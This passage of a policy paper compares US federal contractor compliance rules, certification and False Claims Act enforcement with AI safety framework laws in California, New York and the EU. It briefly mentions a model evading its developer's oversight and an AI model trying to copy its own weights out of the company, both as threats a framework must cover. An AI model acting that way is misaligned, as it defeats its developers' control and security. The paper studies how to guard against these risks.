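The list of internal controls comes from the guidelines that federal judges use to sentence companies. A company convicted of a federal crime can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance and ethics program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) describes this as an incentive for organizations to police themselves. The chapter on organizations took effect in 1991. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of corporate accounting scandals, directed the commission to review the chapter, and the commission revised it in 2004.

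The first version of the contractor ethics rule followed the guidelines only loosely. In November 2007, the agencies proposed a clause that would "more closely match" section 8B2.1 of the guidelines, which defines an effective program. The Justice Department and several commenters had asked for the change (Federal Register, 2007). A second proposal followed in May 2008. The agencies issued the final rule that November (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program*, 2008).

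The clause repeats almost word for word the guidelines' language on due diligence and on an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct, so many large companies already knew the standard. The legal consequence changed, though. A company without a program is worse off under the guidelines if a court convicts it, while a covered contractor without one is in breach of its contract under the clause even if nobody has committed a crime. A federal rule on AI frameworks would similarly turn what is now mostly a voluntary practice into a contractual duty.

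The agencies left out the requirement in section 8B2.1 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2010) that an organization's governing authority, usually its board, understand the program and exercise reasonable oversight of it. The FAR clause requires only that someone at a sufficiently high level be responsible. At an AI company, the executives who want to release a model may also decide whether it is safe enough, so an AI rule would have more reason to involve the board.

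Under section 8B2.1, a company's failure to prevent a particular crime does not necessarily mean that its program was ineffective. This principle would also be worth copying. Without it, any serious incident could count as proof that an AI developer had broken the rule, and developers would have a reason to hide incidents. Investigators should instead ask whether the framework was reasonable and whether the developer followed it.

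### Specific procedures or a management system

An auditor can read an anti-trafficking plan and check whether it bans recruitment fees. But a plan that does can still have no effect, because the five required elements don't include putting someone in charge or giving that person a budget.

The ethics clause covers staffing and money, but it relies on terms that are hard to enforce, such as "adequate" and "periodic." Thomas Reynolds, who had spent 33 years as a procurement official, considered the first version of the rule too vague and too difficult to enforce to correct the misconduct it was aimed at, according to American City & County's *FAR amendment injects ethics requirements into federal contracts*. The 2008 revision answered part of his objection by adding detail about the control system, but the written code is still as undefined as it was in the first version.

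Vague requirements do have some advantages. A list of procedures against known abuses can miss new ones. AI developers face this problem more than construction companies do, because each generation of models can do things the previous one couldn't. A rule that named three dangerous capabilities to test for might be out of date before the first contract under it expired. A management system can adjust if the company is trying to find its own problems.

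A safety framework needs managers who keep looking for new risks and text specific enough that an outsider can tell whether the company followed it.

### What existing laws require in a safety framework

California's and New York's laws list nearly identical contents for a safety framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 created, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards based on assessment results, and reviewing those safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They also include using outside assessors, securing unreleased models, responding to serious incidents, and managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get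 around the developer's oversight.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The framework requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller companies that train such models don't need a framework but must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may consider additional reporting requirements, such as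 making developers send it their frameworks.

The EU code is longer and more demanding, but it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and notes that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The obligations in the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a developer signs. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that non-signatories can demonstrate compliance by other means.

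The table compares these requirements with the two kinds of federal contractor plan. California and New York share a column because they require the same ten topics.

| Element | Anti-trafficking plan | Ethics program | California and New York | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | None required | Someone at a sufficiently high level, with adequate resources | Internal governance practices, which the developer chooses | Defined responsibilities from the board down to operational teams |
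| Reporting channel | Process without retaliation, plus an outside hotline | Anonymous or confidential internal channel | Not among the ten topics | Internal channels and protection from retaliation, as signs of a healthy risk culture |
| Periodic review | No schedule | Periodic | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Staff training | Awareness program | Training for principals and employees | Not among the ten topics | Clear communication of the framework to staff, as an example of good practice |
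| Capability thresholds | None | None | Thresholds the developer uses | Measurable tiers that the developer defines and justifies |
| Model evaluations | None | None | Assessments against the thresholds | State-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing |
| Safeguards tied to results | None | Changes to the program after a risk assessment | Safeguards based on assessment results | Safeguards for each tier, and no release while the risk is unacceptable |
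| Security of model weights | None | None | Protection of unreleased weights | A stated security goal and measures to meet it |

### Elements that carry over

The requirement to name a responsible officer carries over to AI most easily, because any company can appoint one. The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, improves on the FAR's version by separating the executives who manage a risk from those who monitor how they manage it. A developer can comply by giving the monitoring job to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The FAR's ethics clause does not require this separation, so a contractor could put its compliance program under an executive whose bonus depends on sales.

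New York requires each large developer to register three people to receive inquiries from the government, but these contacts need not have any authority over safety.

The federal contracting rules require a reporting channel in both plans, but neither state includes one among the ten topics. California's law does extend whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's final law dropped the whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York will set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, which could work a little like the trafficking hotline. But the law defines an incident narrowly, and a stolen model counts only if someone has already died or been injured.

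An AI company's staff would need a channel for reporting, for example, that managers cut a round of testing short to meet a launch date. An existing ethics hotline might not cover that, since cutting a test short doesn't violate fraud or bribery laws. A rule requiring safety frameworks would therefore have to define departures from the framework as misconduct that employees can report.

The AI rules also require periodic review, and they are stricter than the FAR, which accepts a much vaguer review of ethics programs. California and New York require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires the developer to assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any departures since the last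 assessment and the reasons for them.

Neither state list covers supervising subcontractors, a useful element of the anti-trafficking plan. AI developers rely on other companies to host their models and label their data, so a contractor rule could adapt the anti-trafficking procedures and require developers to monitor companies that hold copies of their models or have access to them.

### Elements with no counterpart

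A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer treats a model as dangerous enough to need more protection. The contracting rules don't need an equivalent because no amount of forced labor or bribery is acceptable.

Model evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. They estimate what a model could do for users the developer has never met, whereas an ethics audit searches a company's records for things that people have done. The estimate may be too low if the testers write poor prompts or withhold tools that a determined attacker would have. The EU code therefore requires developers to account for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities. The auditors who now review federal contractors would need different skills to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

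The ethics program is the closest counterpart to safeguards tied to results, since a contractor must respond to the risks it identifies. But the clause never requires the company to stop the risky activity. If the risk assessment shows that bribery is likely at a foreign office, the company must adjust its controls but can keep the office open. The trafficking clause does require contractors to stop working with violators, but only after a violation.

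The EU code requires developers to act before any harm occurs. They must identify the ways a model could cause systemic harm, analyze each one, and compare the results with their criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is unacceptable, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the analysis. The state laws are weaker on this point. They require developers to describe how they review assessments when deciding whether to deploy, but do not expressly prohibit deployment when the results are bad.

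Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and can often remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The EU code requires developers to state which attackers they intend to keep out. These must include insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company, and an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

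Neither the trafficking clause nor the ethics clause provides wording for this element. Federal cybersecurity rules are a closer model, but they mainly protect the government's information, and the weights belong to the vendor.

### Who decides what risk is unacceptable

Congress has defined the crime of trafficking, and the FAR adds detailed definitions of related conduct. A recruitment fee includes charges for visas, medical examinations, interpreters, airfare and security deposits, whether the worker pays in cash, through a wage deduction, or by working for free. A cleaner in Kuwait who had to buy her own visa to get the job has paid a recruitment fee, even if the contractor considers that acceptable.

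AI developers have much more discretion than federal contractors. The thresholds in California's and New York's laws are those "used by the large frontier developer." The EU code lets developers define the acceptable level of risk, as long as they justify it. A critic could fairly conclude that the precedent does not hold here, since a developer could make its own standard as easy as it liked.

The criticism is partly right, although governments have already defined some of the harms. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behavior, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The law leaves developers to decide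 which test results mean that a model could plausibly contribute to such an incident. Scientists disagree about that question, and a contracting agency would have trouble settling it by regulation.

A rule can require a plan to state a threshold without setting that threshold itself. The FAR works this way in places. Contractors write their own codes of ethics, and the agencies defended this approach in 2007 partly because a code gives the government something to judge conduct against. The trafficking clause also lets a contractor explain why its wages differ from host-country requirements.

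The EU code shows how to do this without accepting just any threshold. Developers must define tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Without that last condition, a framework could consist entirely of thresholds the company had already crossed and accepted. Developers can sometimes use other criteria, but not for the four risks the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, and leave a safety margin in case their tests or safeguards are less reliable than they appear.

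These conditions improve a threshold's form more than its substance. One developer might set its biology threshold at giving a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen, while another might wait until a model could guide a novice through every step. Both thresholds could be measurable, but the second would be easier to comply with. New York's penalties add to the problem. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can owe a civil penalty, so making fewer or looser promises lowers a company's risk of being penalized. Publication may discourage the loosest thresholds, since customers and rivals can compare them, but it is hard to know how much that matters to a company whose customers mostly care about price and performance.

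Requiring a justification is useful only if someone competent reads it and can object. Signatories of the EU code must give the European AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of completing them. A federal contracting officer could receive the same document and be unable to judge whether a biology threshold was too high.

Contracts could at least make it harder for developers to change their thresholds when meeting them becomes inconvenient. If the threshold were a contract term, a developer that wanted to raise it would ordinarily need the agency's agreement, just as it would to change the price. The developer could still propose a weaker threshold in its next bid, and the agency would have to decide whether to buy the model anyway.

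## Certification, false statements and sanctions

Agencies rarely read the plans that contractors keep, so they need another way to hold companies to them. The anti-trafficking rules use a signed certification. A company that signs falsely risks a fraud suit, and the agency can also use contract remedies.

### What a contractor certifies about its anti-trafficking plan

Before award, only the bidder the agency expects to choose (the "apparent successful offeror") has to certify. The FAR provision does not specify an officer, so the company decides who signs. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally.

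The company first certifies that it has implemented a plan to prevent the prohibited activities, monitor for them, and terminate subcontractors that engage in them. Then, after due diligence, it certifies either that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, neither it nor its proposed agents and subcontractors are engaged in any prohibited activity, or that it found abuses and that it or the subcontractor took the appropriate remedial and referral actions. A company that has found abuses can therefore certify truthfully and still win the contract.

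When companies asked the agencies to define due diligence, the agencies replied in the Federal Register that the right amount depends on the circumstances and is a business decision for the contractor. They were more specific about monitoring. A prime contractor with access to the work site should look for signs of trafficking there and inspect any housing provided. If a subcontractor is far away, the prime contractor should review its plan and certification and compare them with public audits and other data.

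Other commenters objected that a bidder can't vouch for subcontractors it hasn't hired yet. The agencies answered that a bidder certifies only for the subcontractors it has proposed at that point. Subcontractors added later must certify when they receive their subcontracts.

After award, the Federal Acquisition Regulation clause requires the contractor to certify again every year, this time about its actual agents and subcontractors. Covered subcontractors certify on the same schedule, but to the company that hired them. The regulation's *Policy* section makes the prime contractor responsible for obtaining these certifications.

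That section calls for a statement that nobody "has engaged" in prohibited activities, but the provision that bidders sign covers only what companies are engaged in now. A bidder whose recruiter stopped charging illegal fees last month could argue that the statement in the provision is true.

Title XVII, as the agencies described it in the Federal Register, requires a company to certify that it has implemented a plan and "is in compliance with that plan," but the FAR certification mentions only implementation. A court might well decide that a company hasn't implemented a plan it ignores, but an AI rule shouldn't leave the point open, because most disputes would be about whether developers follow the frameworks they already have.

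The ethics clause requires no comparable certification. A contractor that never writes its code of ethics or sets up a required control system has breached the contract, but the government has no signed statement to use against it.

### How a false certification becomes a fraud case

A false certification creates liability for triple damages under the False Claims Act only if there is also a claim, usually an invoice, and the government or a whistleblower suing on its behalf shows that the falsehood was knowing and material. The person who signed may also face criminal charges. Perkins Coie (2024) lists liability under the federal law against false statements among the possible consequences for contractors that break the trafficking rules.

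Falsity is easiest to show when the company made an express statement, such as certifying that it had a plan when it had none. If that certification helped it win the contract, every later invoice may be tainted.

Whistleblowers can also sue when the company made no such statement. Under a theory called implied certification, a company that sends an invoice implies that it has followed the important terms of the contract. The Supreme Court accepted a limited version of the theory in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic that billed Medicaid for her care, although many of its staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific representations about the services provided and leaves out violations that make those representations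 misleading.

Under the False Claims Act, knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to check. The government doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a company's knowledge depends on what it believed at the time, not on a reasonable interpretation its lawyers come up with afterward. If a contractor's own compliance staff thought its plan was a sham, the vagueness of a term like "appropriate" would not protect the company.

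Materiality is often the hardest element to prove. Under *Escobar*, a requirement is material if violating it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay, a standard the Court called demanding. Labeling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive, and minor violations aren't material. The Court gave the example of a health contract that also requires American-made staplers. A clinic that bought foreign staplers would have broken the requirement, but it wouldn't have committed fraud if the government would have paid anyway.

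The Court also reasoned that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing about a violation, its payment is very strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. In March 2026, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for AECOM, an infrastructure company accused of improperly billing for labor in Afghanistan. The Army had known about the alleged violations, kept paying, and extended the contract several times, according to Bloomberg Law's *AECOM Defeats Whistleblower's Bid to Reopen Afghanistan Suit* (2026). An earlier ruling from Washington, D.C., in a suit about another Army support contract in Afghanistan, similarly distinguished fraud from ordinary breaches of contract, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Confirms That Mere Contract Breaches and Immaterial Performance Flaws Do Not Establish FCA Liability* (2018).

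An agency can strengthen its position by declaring a requirement material in the contract, as OMB's language for some AI contracts does, but it can lose that advantage if it pays despite known violations.

### The cybersecurity settlements

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence of how these elements work in practice. Defense contractors that handle sensitive government information must implement a list of security controls, describe them in a system security plan, and post a score from their own assessment in a Pentagon database. The company writes the security plan about its own practices, as it does with an anti-trafficking plan.

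On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million. The government alleged that ILC knowingly submitted false claims between 2018 and 2024 by billing for work while failing to meet the security requirements in its contracts (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). The companies did not admit liability. Their parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it bought ILC Dover in June 2024, learned of the problem afterward, and had fixed it by October 2024.

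The allegations were largely about paperwork, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). For most of the period, ILC allegedly failed to develop and update a proper security plan. ILC Astrospace posted no assessment, and ILC Dover had no accurate one. Outside consultants had allegedly told ILC in 2018 and 2024 that dozens of controls were missing, and those warnings would have helped the government prove knowledge. The consultants' findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21, on a scale with a maximum of 110, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026).

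ILC did some of its work under subcontracts, and the government alleged, among other things, that ILC caused other companies to submit false claims. An AI developer that sells through a reseller could be sued on the same theory, even though the reseller sends the invoices.

ILC's former cybersecurity director brought the case and will receive $2.35 million, or about 18 percent of the settlement. He alleged that he had first raised his concerns inside the company. His suit also named the private equity firm that used to own ILC, Ingersoll Rand, and a cybersecurity company that did work for ILC and was accredited to assess other contractors. The Justice Department did not join those claims, and he dropped them.

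Ten days after the ILC announcement, Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and cooling equipment, agreed to pay $5 million in a case involving 25 contracts and subcontracts. The government alleged that the company had failed to control access to protected information and that its security plan did not fully meet the requirements. Two whistleblowers had sued separately. In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over similar allegations about one Pentagon contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

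Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements since the Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021, 11 of them begun by whistleblowers. The government's announcement of the ILC settlement described no breach, as Artiga-Purcell (2026) points out in *Defense Contractor Deal Shows Cyber Attestations' FCA Risk*. This makes the False Claims Act attractive for AI safety, because the government can bring a case over the difference between what a company claimed and what it did, without waiting for a catastrophe.

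### Suits over trafficking

There appears to be no public False Claims Act settlement or judgment over a false certification of an anti-trafficking plan. The two closest cases involved work in Kuwait under contracts that predated the 2015 rule, and the whistleblowers lost both in the trial courts.

In *Hawkins v. ManTech*, former employees who had worked on Army vehicles alleged that the company confiscated their passports, failed to get them proper visas, and threatened them with large fees if they quit early. The court found that compliance with trafficking law was material to the contract, but it dismissed an early version of the complaint because the workers hadn't identified a specific statement that the alleged trafficking made misleading, according to Jones Day's *Recent Qui Tam Actions Predicated on Human Trafficking Allegations* (2021). The workers later revived the suit, and ManTech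 won in August 2025, almost ten years after they first filed it. The judge's opinion is under seal, so her reasons are not public (Bloomberg Law's *ManTech International Stops Whistleblowers' Trafficking Claim* (2025)).

The other suit involved linguists who worked for a joint venture of DynCorp and an AECOM subsidiary. They alleged that the company took their passports, housed them in overcrowded and unsanitary tents, and had them work illegally without their knowledge, which led to some of them being arrested. In this case the court let the fraud claims proceed, reasoning that the government's zero-tolerance policy on trafficking made it plausible that the company had implied compliance to win contracts and get paid. ENR reported that the suit survived another challenge in 2022. In September 2025, however, the judge ruled for the companies on claims about work meant for small businesses,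 because the linguists had relied on news articles, audits and other public sources. The act generally bars whistleblowers from suing over information that is already public, as Bloomberg Law's *DynCorp, AECOM Beat Army Translation Fraud Lawsuit* (2025) explains. The linguists appealed, and the joint venture was defending the ruling before the Fourth Circuit in March 2026, according to Law360's *United States ex rel. Elgasim Mohamed Fadlalla v. DynCorp International LLC* (2025).

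The annual certification would have helped the ManTech workers, because it supplies the kind of specific statement their complaint lacked. No known suit has used it, but Jones Day notes that whistleblower suits start under seal, so some may be pending. Suits may also be rare because the workers who know about the abuse have probably never seen the certification, and the office staff who prepare it may never have met the workers. Where the certification is missing from the contract file, as GAO found in some cases, there may be no false statement to sue over.

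Enforcement also depends on the Justice Department's priorities. Another labor clause in the same part of the FAR requires contractors to verify that their employees may work in the United States. It led to two settlements in 2025, including one of more than $4 million with a New Jersey shipbuilder, when immigration enforcement was central to the administration's agenda (Inside Government Contracts' *E-Verify and the False Claims Act* (2025)). In April 2026, a technology company agreed to pay about $17.1 million over anti-discrimination requirements in its federal contracts, the first settlement under an initiative the department had created the year before (Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026)). Enforcement of an AI safety certification would probably vary in the same way. One administration might enforce it aggressively and the next might ignore it, although whistleblowers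 can sue under either.

### Remedies in the contract

A contracting officer can act against a contractor without a fraud case. On receiving credible information about a trafficking violation, the officer may order the contractor to take specific steps right away, as well as alerting the Inspector General. If the Inspector General's investigation supports the allegation, the agency holds a proceeding in which the contractor can respond, and an official decides whether the allegation is substantiated. If it is, the contracting officer must record the violation in a government database and consider penalties, according to the rules as reprinted by J. J. Keller (2024). The suspension and debarment official can act at any point, even before that decision.

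The trafficking clause allows seven remedies, in addition to any others the government has. The government can use them if the contractor fails to keep the required plan or submit the certification, even if nobody was trafficked. The table shows how each would work against a company selling access to a frontier model.

| Remedy | Use against an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Removing employees from the contract | Little use if the problem is the model or a decision by senior management |
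| Ending a subcontract | Could cut off a developer that sells through a reseller |
| Suspending payments until the contractor fixes the problem | Strong on a $38 million subcontract, meaningless on a $1 deal |
| Loss of an award fee, which is a performance bonus | Only works if the contract has one, and a software subscription usually doesn't |
| Declining to use options to extend the contract | Works at renewal, if the agency can manage without the model |
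| Termination for default or cause | Ends the agency's use of the model, but the public can still use it |
| Suspension or debarment | Blocks new awards across the executive branch |

None of these remedies would let the government stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model to its other customers. They also do little for victims. One commenter on the 2015 rule wanted contractors to pay fixed damages to help compensate trafficked workers, but the agencies replied that neither the statute nor the executive order provided a basis for such damages. A contractor that voluntarily compensates victims may get a lighter penalty.

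The database entry could be a useful sanction because the public can see it. But the agencies chose to post a subcontractor's violation to the prime contractor's record. If an agency bought a model through a reseller, a violation by the developer would appear under the reseller's name.

When choosing a remedy, the contracting officer may treat it as a mitigating factor that the contractor had a plan or awareness program, was complying with it at the time of the violation, and took appropriate remedial action. This gives companies a reason to follow their plans, since otherwise a contractor that inspected every dormitory but missed an abusive recruiter could expect the same treatment as one that inspected none. Some companies asked for a rule that would protect a prime contractor from responsibility for a subcontractor's violations if the prime had its own plan, passed the clause on, and reported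 what it learned. The agencies refused because neither the statute nor the executive order created such a defense, and said they would judge culpability case by case.

If the contracting officer orders a contractor to abate an alleged violation or enforce its plan, failing to do so is an aggravating factor. By then, the contractor can't claim that it didn't know of the problem or misunderstood the plan. The order also makes a vague plan easier to enforce, because an instruction such as "return these workers' passports by Friday" is more specific than a promise to respect workers' rights.

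An AI rule could copy both factors. A developer that followed its framework, reported an unexpected failure and corrected it should fare better than one that skipped the tests. An agency could also order a developer to rerun a promised evaluation or restore a safeguard it had removed. But the trafficking rules work this way only if the contracting officer knows what to order, and an officer who buys software would need technical help to write a sensible order about a biology evaluation.

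### What an AI developer could certify

Suppose a federal contract required an AI developer to certify each year that it had a safety framework, that it followed the framework, and that the framework was adequate.

The government could easily show that a developer had no framework. California already requires large developers to publish theirs, so anyone could check. For the same reason, few developers would lie about having one, and the certification would have little effect on their behavior.

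It is easier to tell whether a developer followed its framework if the framework is specific. If it promises a set of biology tests before every release, the company's records should show whether and when they took place. An employee who knew that managers had skipped them would have a strong case. According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests on road construction work and submitted results containing data copied from earlier submissions. An AI developer that passed off an old model's test results as a new model's could face much the same suit. But if the framework promised only "appropriate testing," almost any testing would arguably satisfy it.

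Adequacy would be harder still to litigate, because experts disagree about which safeguards are enough. Courts have split on a similar question in health care. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors about whether a patient was terminally ill did not make a hospice's claim false. The Third Circuit rejected that approach in *United States ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020) and allowed conflicting medical opinions as evidence of falsity. A developer sued over the adequacy of its framework would probably cite the Eleventh Circuit's decision and present its own expert testimony.

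A second problem is that the government lets AI developers write their own promises, whereas it wrote the cybersecurity controls that ILC allegedly failed to implement. ILC could not have reduced its exposure by choosing easier ones. Fraud suits would therefore give developers another reason, on top of New York's penalties, to keep specific commitments out of their frameworks. A developer's lawyers might also discourage staff from putting doubts in writing, since the consultants' reports at ILC became part of the case against it. Reckless disregard covers a company that refuses to look for problems, but a whistleblower would find it harder to prove without documents.

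It isn't clear that the threat of a suit would change behavior enough to be worth this cost. ILC's alleged violations continued for about three years after the Justice Department began its initiative. The settlement might affect other contractors more than the threat affected ILC, but $13 million is a small sum for a company that earns billions. Half of the payment was restitution, so the government recovered about twice its claimed loss. The loss would be harder to calculate for a chatbot that did its job well. If the agency paid $1 for the chatbot, triple damages would come to $3, plus penalties for each false claim.

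Developers should probably certify facts that an outsider could check, such as which model version they tested, which tests they ran and when, and whether any result crossed a threshold. They could also list any departures from their frameworks. The trafficking certification lets a company report either that it knows of no abuses or that it has dealt with those it found. That choice would be worth keeping, because a developer that had to certify perfect compliance would have a reason not to look for failures. The government would still need to specify minimum tests, because otherwise a developer could promise only one easy test and truthfully certify that it had run it.

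### Debarring a supplier the agency needs

Commenters on the trafficking rule wanted mandatory debarment for contractors that use forced labor. The agencies declined, explaining in the Federal Register that debarment exists to protect the government rather than to punish companies, and that the official in charge has discretion to weigh that protection against fairness to the contractor.

That reasoning makes debarring a leading AI developer unlikely. If the developer's model works well for the agency and the danger is mainly to the public, the official could conclude that debarment would hurt the government more than protect it. Even after a debarment, an agency head can usually find a compelling reason to make an exception, and existing contracts can generally continue.

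Agencies come to depend on a developer because they build software around its model, train their staff on it, and approve it for use with sensitive data, all of which takes time to repeat with a competitor. A debarment would also apply across the executive branch, so one agency's complaint could deprive dozens of others of a model they rely on.

An agency may still be willing to lose one developer when others offer something comparable, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to oppose Anthropic's limits on military use. A contracting officer would have less reason to give up a useful model whose developer had skipped a test meant to protect people outside the agency. And if several developers had weakened their frameworks at the same time, the agency might have no compliant supplier to switch to.

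An agency's dependence on a model also weakens the threat of a fraud suit. If the agency learns that the developer has broken its framework but keeps paying, the developer can use those payments to argue that the framework was never material, as AECOM did successfully. The agency could reduce this risk by objecting in writing and withholding part of the payment until the developer runs the missing test. Withholding is also a more believable threat than debarment because the agency can keep using the model.

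## What audits of anti-trafficking plans found

Contracting officers may ask to see a contractor's anti-trafficking plan, but they don't have to. If they don't ask, the agency should still receive the contractor's certification, but nothing else.

This choice saves time. On six of the 12 contracts that GAO studied in 2024, officials thought that asking for plans before award could discourage bidders or add work that slowed the award. But a contractor can work for years with a poor plan, or none, and the agency may never find out. GAO and the Inspectors General of the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) have looked into this repeatedly.

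### Officials who did not know their duties

GAO published the first of these reviews in November 2014, a few months before contractors had to have plans. It found that procurement officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID did not always know about their anti-trafficking duties or carry them out. GAO sampled seven Defense contracts in U.S. Central Command, whose area includes Afghanistan, Iraq and Qatar. The department had a specific process for monitoring trafficking on five of them. On the other two, it focused on the goods and services the contractors were providing.

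The Defense Department responded with mandatory training for contracting staff, a program manager in Afghanistan, and an optional checklist for officers reviewing contractors' plans.

For a 2021 report, GAO interviewed 14 Army and Navy officials who oversaw contracts in U.S. Southern Command, which covers 31 countries in the Western Hemisphere. Some were contracting officers, and others were contracting officer's representatives, who watch a contractor's day-to-day work on the officer's behalf. Twelve of the 14 did not know they were supposed to monitor contractors for trafficking, and 12 had done no regular monitoring. Five did not know their contracts required an anti-trafficking plan.

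One Army contracting officer believed that construction contracts were exempt because the FAR text does not mention construction by name, although the president's 2012 order that it implements does. The Army Corps of Engineers corrected this with new guidance in March 2021, six years after the plan requirement took effect.

Nobody GAO interviewed objected to the anti-trafficking policy, but they had other duties. One official described anti-trafficking work as perhaps a person's fifth or sixth additional duty. Others focused on making sure contractors delivered the right services. Some representatives' appointment letters did not mention trafficking, so one representative concluded that monitoring it was not part of the job.

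Training was easier to fix. Nine of the 14 had taken a different anti-trafficking course from the one the department requires for contracting staff. After GAO asked, one Navy command checked its records and found that 61 of its 111 representatives had not taken the required course. By January 2021, about 97 percent had taken it.

GAO later closed all six of its 2021 recommendations as implemented. The Army had emailed a job aid to its contracting staff, the Navy had sent out a fact sheet, and the Defense Department had revised its internal reporting. Officials who read these documents should know their duties, but the closures don't show that they started carrying them out. In GAO's next study, no officer on the three Defense contracts had asked for the contractor's plan.

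### Missing and incomplete plans at State and USAID

The State Department's Inspector General went further and collected the plans themselves. Its *Audit of Department of State Actions To Prevent Unlawful Trafficking in Persons* (2022) covered overseas contracts worth at least $550,000 for security, construction, and facility and household services, which have a higher risk of trafficking. The auditors drew a statistical sample of 80 of the 329 contracts. All 80 included the anti-trafficking clause, so the auditors projected that all 329 did.

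The auditors then examined 16 of the 80 more closely. All 16 contractors had certified in a government database that they had read and understood the clause, including its requirement for a plan. The auditors asked for the 16 plans and received 13. One contractor said it had not completed a plan because the contract did not list one among the documents to deliver. Another could not find its plan. In the third case, the contracting officer's representative asked for the plan and never got it.

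None of the 13 plans met all of the auditors' criteria. Most were general corporate policies against trafficking, and only five cited the contract number. None discussed the contract's size and complexity or gave the number of non-US citizens who would work on it.

This finding partly reflects a strict standard. The clause makes the number of foreign workers one factor in tailoring a plan, but it doesn't clearly require every plan to state that number. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has also told agencies that a contractor doesn't need a separate plan for each contract if an existing one is suitable. Apart from the tailoring, five of the 13 plans contained everything they needed.

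The other eight had more basic problems. Five of the 13 plans had no awareness program for employees, and five had no process for reporting violations. Six lacked a recruitment and wage plan, which should ban recruitment fees, one of the main causes of debt bondage.

State Department staff were supposed to use the plans to decide how to monitor each contractor. They had not developed the required monitoring strategy for 15 of the 16 contracts, and had not done the required monitoring on 12. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) partly blamed guidance and training that stressed contracts with migrant workers, although department rules required monitoring on all covered contracts.

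USAID's Inspector General reported even worse results in September 2023, according to GAO. The audit covered 27 awards in Asia, some of them grants or other assistance rather than contracts. Ten of the recipients had no plan, and none of the other 17 had a complete one. Eighteen awards were missing at least one required certification. Seven lacked the correct anti-trafficking clause in the solicitation, the award, or both.

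### Twelve contracts at four agencies

GAO's July 2024 study is the broadest look at the whole process. It covered 12 contracts awarded in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, three each from the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID. GAO chose contracts that were large enough to require a plan and involved work abroad in a country or industry with a higher risk of trafficking. The contracts ranged in value from about $637,000 to $590 million, and seven were for construction.

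The table shows how many of each agency's three contracts passed each step. The FAR required the first three steps. The last three are examples of optional monitoring by officials.

| Step | Homeland Security | Defense | State | USAID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-trafficking clause included | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 12 |
| Certification provision in the solicitation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 12 |
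| Required certifications obtained | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 12 |
| Interviews with workers, site visits or similar checks | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 12 |
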